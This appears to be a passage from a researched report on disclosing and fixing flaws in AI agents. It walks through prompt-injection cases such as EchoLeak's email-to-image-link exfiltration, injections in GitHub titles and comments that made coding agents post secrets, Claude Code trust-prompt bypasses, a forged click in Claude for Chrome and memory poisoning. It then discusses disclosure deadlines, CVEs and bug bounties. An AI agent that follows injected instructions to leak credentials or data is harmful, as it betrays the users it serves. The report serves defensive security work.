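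This was a direct injection, because the instructions came from the user. Anthropic's model defences check whether an action matches what the user seems to want, and here the user had asked for exactly what Claude did. Anthropic argues that a human contractor would have followed the same instructions. It thinks the only defences that would have worked were blocking the outgoing request and keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach.

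The exercise tested only one prompt, so its success rate (95% confidence interval: about 80% to nearly 100%) does not show how often Claude falls for phishing in general. The result is important because an ordinary-looking request got past the model's defences almost every time, when a simple network rule could have stopped every attempt.

Anthropic's staff then shared the working prompt on the company's internal Slack, until someone pointed out that some of its agents read Slack. Staff added a unique marker to the discussion to detect whether an agent picked up the prompt. Triage teams have the same problem, since every good injection report contains live attack text. They should store these reports where agents can't read them, and any AI tool that sorts incoming reports should have no access to private data or the open internet.

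### Retesting Claude Code's trust question

A programmer who downloads a project from the internet may also download settings that tell Claude Code to run commands. Before running them, Claude Code is supposed to ask whether the user trusts the folder. Researchers repeatedly found ways for a malicious project to run its commands anyway.

Donenfeld and Vanunu reported three flaws in this process, and Nizry described two more in *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*. Others appear in GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025), the OSV entry and a notice from the security company Rapid7.

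| Source | What a malicious project could do | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Donenfeld and Vanunu, reported July 21, 2025 | Run commands as soon as the user accepted the folder, with no separate approval | A clearer warning, August 26 |
| Donenfeld and Vanunu, reported September 3 | Approve its own tool connections and run commands before the user answered | No connection starts before approval, September 22 |
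| Donenfeld and Vanunu, reported October 28 | Send the user's API key to an attacker before the user answered | No requests before approval, December 28 |
| GitLab, published November 19 | Run code through the settings of Yarn, a tool that installs software packages | An automatic update |
| Nizry | Run code through Git, the tool that tracks changes to a project, or through Claude Code's own settings | Version 2.0.71, by December 16 |
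| OSV | Choose a permissive mode that skipped the question | Version 2.1.53 |
| Rapid7 | Pass itself off as a folder the user already trusted | Version 2.1.84 |

Anthropic fixed the three flaws that Check Point reported in Claude Code in 36, 19 and 61 days, all within the 90 days that Project Zero allows. The first fix was the weakest because it only improved the warning. The second and third changed the order of Claude Code's steps so that a project's settings could no longer take effect before the user answered. Anthropic describes the general fix as waiting until the user accepts the folder before reading or running any of the project's settings.

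Nizry's case shows why a retest should cover more than the reported attack. Claude Code had been running a Git command before asking its question, and a project's Git settings could make that command launch a program of the attacker's choice. Anthropic stopped running the command early in version 2.0.34, and a retest of the original attack would have shown that it no longer worked. But version 2.0.50 still ran several other Git commands before the question, and one of them could check digital signatures using a program that the project could choose. Microsoft and JetBrains had already needed to fix an almost identical Git problem in their programming tools.

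Nizry started by logging which files Claude Code opened and which commands it ran before the question appeared. Developers could turn this into a regression test, which checks that a change hasn't brought back an old fault. For each new version, the test would open a malicious folder, leave the question unanswered, and fail if Claude Code ran a command from the project or sent anything over the network. This would catch many unreported flaws. A second test would have to check that the question appears for every new folder, because the last two flaws in the table worked by suppressing it. Rapid7 lists the last one as affecting only versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83, which suggests that an update introduced it.

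These tests have clear results because ordinary code controls when the question appears. A regression test for an injection needs many trials of each attack on every model the product offers, and an alarm if the attack's success rate rises. It should also check the network block separately by having a test program attempt the forbidden upload. Otherwise, a broken block could go unnoticed because the model happened to refuse the attack.

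Some companies would reject flaws like these. GitHub regards downloading a project as a decision to trust its code, and it generally rejects prompt injections in content that the user chose to give an AI tool. Anthropic had a stronger reason to accept them, because its product asked users for a decision and then acted before they made it. GitHub's rule is also harder to apply to agents that gather their own material. When Maria asked for a summary of her mail, she didn't choose to trust the stranger who had written to her.

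### More reports than engineers can check

Triage teams have to do all this work while the number of reports grows. The best figures come from curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data. Its maintainers also have to tell real flaws from reports that only sound plausible, though curl isn't an AI agent.

Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, reports in posts collected under daniel.haxx.se's *The pressure* that the project's bug bounty began in April 2019 and led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. In earlier years, more than 15% of reports were real vulnerabilities. From the start of 2025, the share fell below 5%, so the maintainers were dismissing more than nineteen reports for every real flaw, up from fewer than six. Stenberg blamed AI-generated reports and people who exaggerated whatever they found. Curl ended the bounty on January 31, 2026.

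At first the number of reports fell sharply. But from about March, curl received reports at about twice the 2025 rate, more than one a day, and they were long, detailed and far more often correct. Halfway through one release cycle, the team already had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities to announce, a record for the project. Stenberg was spending almost all his working days on security reports, and he worried about his colleagues' health.

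Ending payments may have removed the incentive to submit invented bugs, but it could not reduce the work of handling real ones. For each real flaw, someone still has to verify the claim, write a patch, work out which versions the flaw affects and draft an advisory. Better intake filters would not help much with this work, which calls for more engineers or better repair tools.

HackerOne had the same trouble with the Internet Bug Bounty, a shared fund that had paid curl's rewards. HackerOne paused submissions because AI had let people report flaws faster than the recipients could sort and fix them, according to Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026). The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Reports Disrupt Bug Bounty Programs* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, also lists Bugcrowd and the open-source project Nextcloud among those overwhelmed.

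In March 2026, Google warned of a surge in AI-generated reports, many of them describing imaginary or trivial bugs (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). On October 1, it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bug bounty, which covers projects such as the programming language Go. Google said "the vast majority" of the automated submissions were invalid (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). It promised an update in the first quarter of 2027 and directed researchers to its other programmes in the meantime.

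Not every programme has seen a surge in reports. HackerOne's figures showed that reports to comparable open-source bounties, including those of Ruby, Node and Rails, stayed flat or fell slightly in the year when curl's rose sharply. Google paid out a record $17.1 million across its bounties in 2025 and expected to pay more in 2026, so the pause doesn't mean it has lost interest in outside research.

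Valid reports can also be duplicates. Researchers using similar AI tools on the same product will probably find many of the same flaws as each other and the developer's own staff. Anthropic paid Ayush Paul nothing for reporting the letter-by-letter leak, saying it had already identified the problem internally. Outsiders can't check such a claim, but a developer could make it checkable without revealing the flaw. It could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each internal finding on the day it records it, then show the matching document when a duplicate arrives.

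### GitHub's restructuring and its cost to newcomers

GitHub tried to reduce the number of weak reports without closing its bounty. It allows researchers to use AI tools, but they must reproduce a finding and have a working proof of concept before they submit it. It also stopped paying for findings that lead to a code or documentation fix but pose no significant security risk, and now sends the researchers company merchandise instead.

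The larger change took effect on July 27, 2026, when GitHub (2026) introduced separate payments for the public and for an invitation-only group. Researchers qualify for the group through any one row of this table:

| Severity | Public payment | Invitation-only payment | Findings needed to qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 | Seven |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 | Four |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 | Two |
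| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more | One |

According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026), GitHub cut public payments by at least half at every level. Critical findings had previously earned public researchers $20,000 to $30,000 or more. Reports already waiting kept the old terms. Members of the private group also get faster responses and closer contact with GitHub's engineers.

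Under the new system, a newcomer who qualifies with four medium findings earns $8,000 for them, while an established researcher would earn $30,000 for the same four. GitHub also limits submissions from people whose "signal", HackerOne's measure of the quality of their past reports, is below a threshold. They get up to four initial submissions to establish a record. The chance that all four are invalid is 6% for someone whose reports are valid half the time and 41% for someone whose reports are valid one time in five.

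Curl's maintainers considered charging a small fee per report, which would also discourage careless submissions. They decided against it because international payments and refunds would create more work and the fee would keep out some people with real findings. GitHub's limit costs a newcomer no money, and a record of good reports is better evidence of skill than the ability to pay. However, reputation systems depend on the triage team closing the right reports. GitHub warns that closing a report as not applicable can lower the researcher's signal. If a reviewer wrongly closed a newcomer's injection report as a model safety issue, as Anthropic did with Rehberger's, the newcomer could lose one of four chances and some reputation, and would have little standing to dispute the decision.

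## When should a finding be published, and who should be told?

Researchers who report a flaw in an agent usually wait before publishing it so that the vendor can fix it. Many security companies set this waiting period in advance, most often at 90 days. Agent vendors have varied in how quickly they respond. When Johann Rehberger published a month-long series of agent flaws in August 2025, some vendors had shipped fixes within two weeks of his reports, while others had not given him a useful answer for months. Even after publication, a company running an old version of an agent may never hear of the flaw unless the vendor issues an advisory (a public notice of the affected versions and what users should do) or a CVE (a public identifier that security scanners look for).

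### How a deadline works

While a flaw is secret, users keep using the affected feature because they don't know about the risk. Secrecy protects them if no attacker has found the flaw, since publication could show attackers how to exploit it before a repair is ready. But if an attacker already knows, secrecy only keeps users from switching the feature off. A publication deadline gives the vendor time to repair the flaw and limits how long users stay uninformed. The researcher has to set it at the start, because a vendor that expects the researcher to wait indefinitely has little reason to prioritize the repair.

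The right length depends partly on how soon somebody else is likely to find the same flaw. Suppose attackers have a 10% chance of finding it independently in any given month. Their chance over $n$ months is

$$1-0.9^{n},$$

which comes to 10% for one month, 27% for three and 41% for five. If better tools doubled the monthly chance to 20%, a three-month wait would carry a 49% risk. To keep the risk at 27%, the researcher would have to publish after about six weeks.

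Those rates are invented, but finders have reason to think flaws now stay hidden for less time. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation, recorded a spike in severe published vulnerabilities. The monthly record was about 490 before Anthropic's Mythos model appeared. Epoch thinks easier discovery almost certainly explains some of the increase, though more people may also be looking. Rehberger had already argued in Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025) that vendors must triage and repair flaws faster because attackers will use AI too.

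Shorter deadlines are hardest on teams that already receive more valid reports than they can handle, as curl's maintainers do. If such a team misses the deadline, users learn about a flaw they can't yet patch. Users of an agent can often reduce their risk without a patch, such as by disconnecting the agent from their mail, so an early warning is more useful to them than it would be for a flaw deep inside an operating system.

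### What finders promise vendors

Project Zero's 90 days remain the model for most policies, but finders differ on extensions and on what happens after a fix.

| Finder | Deadline | Extension | Once a fix is out | If the vendor doesn't reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days | 14 days if a patch is about to ship | Details follow 30 days after a timely fix | Publishes at the deadline |
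| Zenity | 90 days | At Zenity's discretion | May publish at once | Tries again after 15 days, then publishes at the deadline |
| Mindgard | 90 days in one clause, 30 in another | Usually up to 30 days, renewable | No set wait | Makes at least three attempts over 30 days or more, then moves to publication |
| Anthropic, from January 1, 2027 | 30 days for critical and high severity, 45 for the rest | 14 days | Full details usually follow after 30 days | Goes to an outside coordinator after 15 days, then publishes at the deadline |

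Zenity, which sells security products for AI agents, first reports a flaw through the vendor's official reporting channel or security address. The report includes a publication timeline and enough detail to reproduce the flaw. If the vendor responds within 30 days, the two set up an encrypted channel for the technical evidence. Zenity will not use any channel that requires a non-disclosure agreement or other confidentiality terms. This lets it decide when to publish, but it gives up any bounty whose rules require secrecy.

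If Zenity publishes without the vendor's cooperation, it includes a summary of its attempts to contact the vendor, so readers can judge whether it tried hard enough. It is also open to including the vendor's comment, even if the vendor denies that the finding is a vulnerability. Zenity may publish as soon as a fix appears. This suits a hosted service, where every user gets the fix at the same time, but for installed software it could help attackers, who can read the details before users have updated.

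Mindgard, another AI security company, states in its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* that it enforces a 90-day deadline, but the policy's detailed timeline has it publishing 30 days after the first report. A vendor that receives a report from Mindgard should ask on the first day which deadline applies.

Mindgard's policy also has the most useful rules on what counts as fixing an agent. It accepts a filter, hardened standing instructions or a change in how the agent retrieves data as a fix, even if the model itself is unchanged. Mindgard judges a fix by how well it holds up, and may keep a case open if simply rewording the prompt gets past it. It will consider giving a vendor extra time to retrain a model, but only if the vendor protects users in the meantime. Project Zero's deadline doesn't need such rules because researchers and vendors can usually agree on whether a patch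 for an ordinary bug works.

#### Anthropic's shorter deadlines

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws that Anthropic finds in other people's software, whether open-source code or closed code it has permission to test. Until the end of 2026, Anthropic gives vendors 90 days before publishing details. For flaws it reports from January 1, 2027, it will aim to publish details after 30 days if the flaw is critical or high-severity and after 45 days otherwise. If a patch appears before that deadline, it will aim to publish then.

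If attackers are already using a flaw, the target falls to seven days, and a maintainer who is actively working on a fix can get seven more. Anthropic will generally accept the maintainer's view of a flaw's severity, which also determines the deadline. It may wait longer than 30 days to publish full details if users need more time to install a patch.

Thirty days is not much time for a volunteer maintaining a project in the evenings. Anthropic tries to reduce the work by having a person confirm each finding, attaching a possible patch where it can, and agreeing on a pace before sending many reports to one project. Whether this makes up for having two thirds less time will depend on how often maintainers can use the patches.

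Anthropic sets no such limit on itself, since its public bounty names no date after which researchers may publish without its consent. The slowest fix for the Claude Code flaws that Check Point reported took 61 days, longer than the new 45-day target allows even with the full 14-day extension. Some of Anthropic's fixes are hard, but that doesn't justify the difference, because some of other people's fixes are hard too.

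Finders often negotiate the publication date. The security company Tenable (2025) delayed publishing a flaw while Google worked on a repair, according to Tenable's timeline. Google reported in August that the code was complete, then asked in September for publication on October 1, and Tenable agreed. The delay was easier to justify because Google kept reporting progress and had already paid a bounty.

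### The convention tested on twelve makers of agents

In August 2025, Rehberger published 29 posts on flaws in AI agents, most of them coding agents, after first reporting the flaws privately. The posts, listed in Embrace the Red's *Wrap Up*, cover products from twelve makers. In Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025), he wrote that every coding agent he reviewed had flaws.

Four of the twelve makers, including Anthropic, had repaired the main flaws by the time Rehberger described them. Anthropic's Claude Code asked users to approve most commands but ran a few harmless-looking ones without asking, including some that look up internet addresses. An injected instruction could make it look up a name that contained a stolen secret, which sent the secret to a server the attacker controlled. Rehberger reported this on May 26, and Anthropic fixed it in 11 days and assigned a CVE, according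 to *Agentic ProbLLMs*, his slides for a talk that December (Rehberger, 2025).

Embrace the Red's *AWS Kiro* reports that AWS, Amazon's cloud division, took 12 days to stop its coding assistant Q Developer from running arbitrary commands and about three weeks to repair its programming environment Kiro. Embrace the Red's *Amp Code* reports that Sourcegraph promptly fixed its agent Amp. Microsoft fixed GitHub Copilot on August 12, the day of Rehberger's post about it. Cursor's flaw had a CVE.

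The other seven had done less.

| Maker and product | Wait before publication | What the maker had done |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | About ten months | Fixed the reported bypass by December 2025 |
| Google, Jules | 84 days | Left some weaknesses open |
| Butterfly Effect, Manus | About 12 weeks | Stayed in contact, but made no clear commitment |
| Cognition, Devin | 122 days | Acknowledged the report, then stopped answering |
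| Windsurf | About three months | Acknowledged the report, then stopped answering |
| All-Hands AI, OpenHands | Nearly five months | Promised to look at the report, but shipped no fix |
| Cline | About 90 days | Never discussed a fix |

A third of the makers gave Rehberger no useful answer in three months or more. Part of the trouble was finding someone to read the report. He could find no security channel at Manus, so he wrote to its ordinary support address, according to Embrace the Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet*. Cline had a security channel, but nobody seemed to be checking it. After 35 days he opened a public ticket to point this out, and the project closed it the same day without addressing the flaw, according to Embrace the Red's *Cline*. Windsurf had just lost its chief executive and core staff, which may be a better explanation for its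 silence than indifference.

#### Did publication help?

Two companies that had been silent replied to Rehberger once he published his findings. All-Hands AI replied on the day of his post, though Embrace the Red's *OpenHands and the Lethal Trifecta* notes that an email he sent the day before might have prompted the reply. After Embrace the Red's *Hijacking Windsurf* appeared, Windsurf told him it would work on fixes but gave no date. Cognition had still not answered his questions about a fix or a joint publication date when Embrace the Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection* was published.

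Mindgard had a similar experience after privately reporting a flaw in Cursor in December 2025. The flaw let an attacker run any code on a user's machine without the user clicking anything. According to Mindgard's *Cursor 0day*, Mindgard tried for seven months to get a proper response. Cursor's security chief at one point blamed a failed automation for the lost report, and the company invited Mindgard to its private bug bounty program. Mindgard published in July 2026 with the flaw still unpatched, and advised users to open unfamiliar projects only in an isolated virtual machine. Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* reports that Cursor then gave the press a detailed answer and conceded that it should have told Mindgard directly what it had decided.

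These cases support Schneier's old claim that vendors respond to publicity. They are weaker evidence that publicity gets flaws fixed, since replying to journalists takes much less work than fixing a flaw. Rehberger is also unusually well known in the field, and a lesser-known researcher with the same finding might have waited longer.

#### Why so many flaws stayed open

In *The Summer of Johann*, which covers half a month, Willison (2025) found that an alarming number of vendors had not fixed a flaw within 90 or 120 days. He thought most of the fixes would have made the products much less useful. That fits Devin, which could run any command, browse anywhere and open its machine to the internet, and would be a different product without those powers.

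It doesn't fit several other flaws. OpenHands, Cline and Windsurf all displayed images from any website, so a secret could leak through an image's address, much as Maria's figures leaked through a link. Each maker could have closed that route by showing images only from approved sites, and few programmers would have missed images from other sites. The makers had plenty of time to fix these flaws within 90 days but didn't use it.

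Google's case involved a disagreement as well as a delay. Rehberger told Google that injected instructions could make Jules download and run an attacker's program. According to Embrace the Red's *Jules Zombie Agent*, Google classed this as an abuse risk, closed the ticket 12 days later because a team was already tracking the issue, and didn't answer his questions about timing. He published 74 days after his report. When a vendor closes a ticket and gives no sign that it needs more time, a researcher has little reason to wait out the last 16 days of a 90-day window. Google had asked to see his posts in advance, and he sent them a week before *Google Jules* appeared.

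#### How much to publish

Rehberger varied how much detail he published. He withheld the working attack text for Windsurf and Cline and blacked out parts of it for Manus, but still showed which features leaked data. Users could then protect themselves, and the makers had been warned. He was less cautious with OpenHands, where he showed how to get past the model's refusals even though the flaw was still unfixed.

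Withholding an injection's text probably stops only unskilled attackers. Rehberger found that the same injection often worked on several agents, and anyone who knows that Cline fetches images from strangers' websites knows what an injection has to do. But readers lose very little when the text is withheld, because a user doesn't need the exact wording to decide whether to switch a feature off.

His last post described AgentHopper, an experimental virus that spreads when a coding agent reads an infected project and copies the infection into its user's other projects. He built it from flaws in Copilot, Amp, Q Developer and Kiro that their makers had already fixed. It also needed his approval to spread and would run only from certain internet addresses. He could therefore show how separate flaws combine into a more serious threat without giving anyone a virus they could use.

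### Should researchers report every injection privately?

Michael Bargury, a co-founder of Zenity, thinks vendors ask for private reports too often. In *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, he objects to the assumption that a responsible researcher who hijacks an agent must tell its maker and nobody else. His premise is that prompt injection can't be fixed. A vendor can block a successful prompt once it is reported, but researchers will find another, often on the same day. Calling the flaw "fixed" then does harm, because defenders relax though the danger hasn't changed.

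He argues that an injection demonstrates the vendor's choice to accept some risk in exchange for a more powerful agent, since anything an agent can do for its user it can also do for an attacker who takes control. Companies that buy agents need vivid examples to judge that tradeoff, and vendors need public scrutiny to make them hold back dangerous features. When findings are reported privately, buyers don't see the examples and vendors don't face the scrutiny.

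Bargury would treat prompt injections like malware. Nobody reports a new virus to Microsoft as a Windows vulnerability, because operating systems are meant to run programs. Security companies instead share the virus's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, and nobody claims that blocking one hash solves malware. He would reserve private disclosure for mistakes in an agent's architecture, which a vendor may not have noticed and can fix.

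The comparison with a malware database is imperfect because a prompt has no fingerprint as useful as a file's hash. Defenders can use a hash to recognise a malicious file, but nobody can rebuild the file from it, so publishing the hash is safe. Changing one word of a prompt changes its hash, so a blocklist of hashes would catch almost nothing, and publishing the prompt itself gives it to attackers. Defenders could instead share a description of the technique and the route the data took, but this is closer to Rehberger's censored posts than to a malware database.

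Rehberger accepts the premise but still reports privately. He wrote about Windsurf that prompt injection itself has no reliable fix, so for security developers have to limit what the model's output can do. His reports therefore propose changes to ordinary code, such as adding a list of approved websites or a request for permission. Several makers adopted such changes within weeks. Bargury's own rule would also keep the flaws Rehberger reports private, because they are flaws in architecture.

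The two therefore disagree about fewer cases than the title of Bargury's post suggests. If some change in the code around the model would stop the attack however it was worded, a private report with a deadline gives the vendor something to fix. If the attack shows only that the model can still follow a stranger's instructions, using powers the vendor has openly given it, a long silence protects few people. Even then, a short notice to the vendor would be sensible, because researchers sometimes misjudge what engineers can change.

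The two can be hard to separate, as ChatGPT shows. OpenAI had tried to stop leaks through images by checking each address against a list of safe sites. The list included a Microsoft cloud domain where anyone can rent storage and read its access logs, so an attacker could receive data at an approved address. In Embrace the Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, Rehberger wrote that he had reported this bypass in October 2024 and the root cause more than two years before the post. OpenAI could fix each bypass, so private reports made sense. But a user who heard only that OpenAI had fixed the latest one would have been falsely reassured, which is what worries Bargury. Mindgard keeps a case open while a simple variation of the attack still works, which is a reasonable answer to his concern if vendors accept it.

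### EchoLeak and the attacks on code workflows

An advisory or a CVE informs many more people of a finding than a blog post does, but vendors have been inconsistent about issuing them for prompt injections.

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which searches a company's mail and documents to answer its employees' questions. Researchers at the start-up Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data with one email and no click. The attack went roughly as follows:

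1. The attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions worded as if for a human reader, and Microsoft's injection filter let it through.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question about work. Copilot searched for relevant material and pulled in the email along with confidential files.
3. The model followed the instructions and wrote an image link with confidential data inside the address. The link used an unusual format that Microsoft's link filter missed.
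4. The employee's browser fetched the image automatically. It was supposed to load images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft service that would pass the request on to the attacker.

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, and both companies disclosed it on June 11, so Aim had waited well past 90 days. Microsoft said that the flaw had affected no customers and that customers did not need to act, but it still published an identifier, CVE-2025-32711, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

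Aonan Guan's attacks on three agents in GitHub's automated workflows had a different outcome. He worked on them with researchers from Johns Hopkins University and named the method "Comment and Control", according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. The agents read the titles and comments that people post on a software project, and anyone can post them on a public project.

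The Next Web explains how each theft worked. Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review checks proposed code changes for flaws. Guan put instructions in the title of one such change, and Claude ran his commands and included the resulting secrets in its review, which the tool posted as a comment. For Google's Gemini tool, he added a false section of "trusted" content to a bug report, and Gemini posted its own access key. For GitHub's Copilot Agent, he hid the instructions in a part of a bug report that the agent reads but the web page doesn't display.

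GitHub had tried to protect its agent by removing secrets from the agent's environment, scanning its output for anything resembling a key, and limiting its network access. Guan got past all three protections, according to ThreatCluster, a site that collects security reports. Network limits help little here because the agent has to be able to write to GitHub, where an attacker can read what it writes.

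Anthropic received Guan's report in October 2025, confirmed that the attack could also steal GitHub keys, and raised its severity from 9.3 to 9.4. It paid him in November. GitHub at first called his finding a known issue that it couldn't reproduce, then paid in March 2026. Google paid $1,337, according to ThreatCluster, though earlier reports left out the payment. When Guan published in April 2026, none of the three companies had issued an advisory or a CVE.

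The scores don't explain why only EchoLeak got a public identifier, since Anthropic rated Guan's attack slightly higher than Microsoft rated EchoLeak. Anthropic added a security note to its tool's documentation, and it had an argument for doing no more. It had designed the tool to review code from trusted contributors and had warned that it wasn't hardened against prompt injection. By that argument, users who let the tool read strangers' proposals took on the risk themselves.

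The argument would be a better reason to lower the severity score than to stay silent. An advisory can state this condition and tell users not to run the tool on strangers' proposals while it has access to secrets. A new user may see the warning in the documentation, but someone who set up the tool a year ago has no reason to reread it. A vendor can also assign a CVE after only a partial repair, because a CVE can be assigned before any fix exists.

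#### What changed afterwards

Vendors have since issued more identifiers for flaws of this kind. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, researchers presented further attacks on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each attack began with a single malicious bug report on GitHub. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that all three companies released mitigations and that Anthropic assigned CVE-2026-54316. These flaws were separate from Guan's, so the new identifier doesn't show that anyone later assigned one to his findings.

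In 2025 AWS told Rehberger that it would issue neither an advisory nor a CVE for an attack on Q Developer that used invisible characters, according to Embrace the Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection*. Embrace the Red's *Amazon Q Developer* complains that AWS assigned no CVE to another flaw, although Microsoft assigned one to a GitHub Copilot flaw with the same impact. The attack that leaked secrets through address lookups worked on both Claude Code and Q Developer, but only the Claude Code flaw got a CVE.

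AWS published an advisory, *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), on October 7, 2025, almost 12 weeks after its first repair. It covers four of Rehberger's posts, and in it AWS thanks his blog, Embrace the Red. The advisory lists Kiro 0.1.42 as the affected version but earlier describes it as the release with the fix, so a customer running 0.1.42 can't tell from the advisory whether to update.

By 2026, AWS was assigning CVEs to similar flaws. AWS (2026) assigned one to a flaw in all versions of Kiro before 0.11 that let crafted instructions write to sensitive files and so run commands. In August, AWS published *CVE-2026-18655* (2026), whose title describes the use of prompt injection to steal login credentials through one of its connectors for AI assistants.

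### Why installed software needs more notice

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, so every customer got the fix at once. But an agent that runs on a customer's machine or in a customer's automated workflows changes only when someone updates it. Many programmers also "pin" the tools in a workflow, keeping each one at an exact version until they choose another. Security teams recommend this because it prevents an attacker who takes over a tool from slipping a malicious update into everyone's projects.

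If a vendor fixes a flaw without publishing a CVE record, teams that always run the latest version still get the fix, but more careful teams that pin their software to a specific version stay vulnerable. Their scanners compare installed versions with published CVE records, so they can't flag a flaw that has no record. The Next Web points out that teams pinned to older versions of the three tools Guan attacked might never learn of the danger.

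A usable notice names the version that fixes the flaw, so any team can check its own workflow in a minute. In a later case, Microsoft reported that Claude Code's GitHub tool removed secrets before it ran commands, but still let the agent open a system file that held the same secrets. Anthropic blocked access to such files in version 2.1.128.

Even when a vendor fixes a flaw quickly, a late advisory can leave users unaware of the risk. In July 2025, a hacker inserted an instruction into AWS's Q Developer extension that told it to delete data from users' computers. The Information criticised AWS for being slow to publish an advisory, a standard step in the software industry. AWS said it had fixed the problem and that no customer had lost data. But until the advisory appeared, people who had installed the extension had little information to help them tell whether their copy was affected.

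Users of hosted services need less information because they have nothing to install. But a company whose assistant could have leaked files for months may want to search its logs, replace passwords or warn its own customers. A version number doesn't help with this, so the notice should give the dates when the service was vulnerable and describe any traces an attack would have left. Since 2024, Microsoft has published CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers don't need to do anything, which is why EchoLeak has one.

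### OpenAI's rules on CVEs

OpenAI (2025) follows the older view that CVE identifiers are for software people install. Under a policy published on November 20, 2025, it will generally assign CVEs to vulnerabilities in software it distributes, including those that users must act to resolve. It will generally not reserve them for flaws on its servers. To qualify, a flaw must be exploitable and important, which rules out misconfigurations and extra layers of defence. It must also come from outside OpenAI's normal internal security work.

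OpenAI excludes model safety issues, such as jailbreaks, hallucinations and ways around its content policies. It doesn't name indirect prompt injection, so an injection that compromised a user's computer by making an installed copy of its coding agent Codex run an attacker's commands could qualify. But OpenAI could also classify the model's response to the injection as a safety issue, and a researcher would have little basis in the wording to dispute that unless a check in the installed code had failed.

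The rule on servers matters more for ChatGPT, where a leak as serious as EchoLeak would normally get no CVE because OpenAI would fix it on its own servers. OpenAI could still write about the leak, but customers would have no standard record to search for.

OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports within three business days and often reserves an identifier while it is still working on a fix. It asks the researcher to keep the finding private until a fix or sufficient mitigation is in place, and then to agree with it on a publication date. The policy sets no time limit, so a finder with its own deadline, such as Zenity or Mindgard, should give OpenAI the date in its first report. A researcher who also wants a CVE should identify the installed component that failed and the versions that contain it.

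## What happens when one flaw affects many developers' agents?

A researcher whose injection works on five companies' agents has five disclosures to manage. Each company has its own scope, reporting form and repair schedule, and no organisation makes sure that all five hear about the problem. Several bodies can pass a report on, and a new form called FLARE-AI lets a researcher write one report and send it to many recipients, but none of these can make a vendor respond.

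### Why one technique works on many agents

All agents built on language models share the weakness that makes prompt injection possible. Their developers have also added much the same features, so attackers can send stolen data out of different agents in the same ways. In August 2025, Willison described stealing data by putting it in an image's web address as an attack already seen in "dozens of previous systems".

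Models from different companies also learn from similar text and similar training tasks, so manipulative wording that works on one often works on another. AI browsers, in which an agent reads and clicks through web pages for the user, are one example. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company LayerX got past the guardrails of several of them, including ChatGPT Atlas and Comet. That August, *Claude, Gemini, Comet* (Zahn, 2026) reported that a single email had hijacked five AI browsers. The attack worked on Claude even in the mode that asks the user's permission before acting.

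Agents from different makers may also use the same parts. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an agent can inherit a weakness from a tool without the agent's developer knowing. In April 2026, OX Security described a design flaw in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A small blog, anim.hr (2026), reported that the flaw affected more than 200,000 servers, as well as tools including Cursor, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot.

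A shared flaw can do much more damage in one agent than in another. The same injection may achieve little against an agent in a sandbox with few tools, but steal files from one with broad access to the user's disk and passwords. Researchers therefore have to test each product separately, and vendors may rate the severity of the same technique differently.

### Four findings in July 2026

Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four pieces of research in about ten days of July 2026. They concerned a browser extension that other extensions could hijack, poisoned memory, a cheap backdoor in a model's weights, and connectors that change after users approve them. Constantin argued that in all four, an agent trusts something without checking where it came from. But the flaws spread between products in different ways, and a researcher would have to tell different people about each.

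#### A forged click in Claude for Chrome

Anthropic's browser extension, Claude for Chrome, starts one of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks a button on Anthropic's website. Manifold Security found that the extension never checked whether a person had made the click. Any other extension able to run a script on that website could fake the click and start a task that reads the user's Gmail, calendar or latest Google document. The user had to approve the task by default, but in "Act without asking" mode it ran silently.

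Manifold reported this on May 21, along with a second weakness that could let an attacker switch off the approval step if some later bug exposed it. Anthropic closed both reports the next day. It said an earlier LayerX report, known as ClaudeBleed, already covered the fake click and was still open. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic's internal report on that problem was marked as resolved before June 9, yet Manifold found the code unchanged on July 7. As of July 14, there was no patch, CVE or advisory. Outsiders couldn't tell whether "resolved" meant a fix was coming or Anthropic had accepted the remaining risk.

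The attack worked with every Claude model Manifold tried, because the fault was in the extension's code. Nothing suggests that it affected other companies, so this is the only one of the four findings where it was obvious who should receive the report. But the finding became hard to track after Anthropic merged it into another report.

#### Poisoned memory

Personal agents such as OpenClaw keep notes about their users between conversations. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write an email that makes such an agent save a false fact or preference without mentioning it, then act on it in a later conversation. The attacker sends only one email and gets no feedback.

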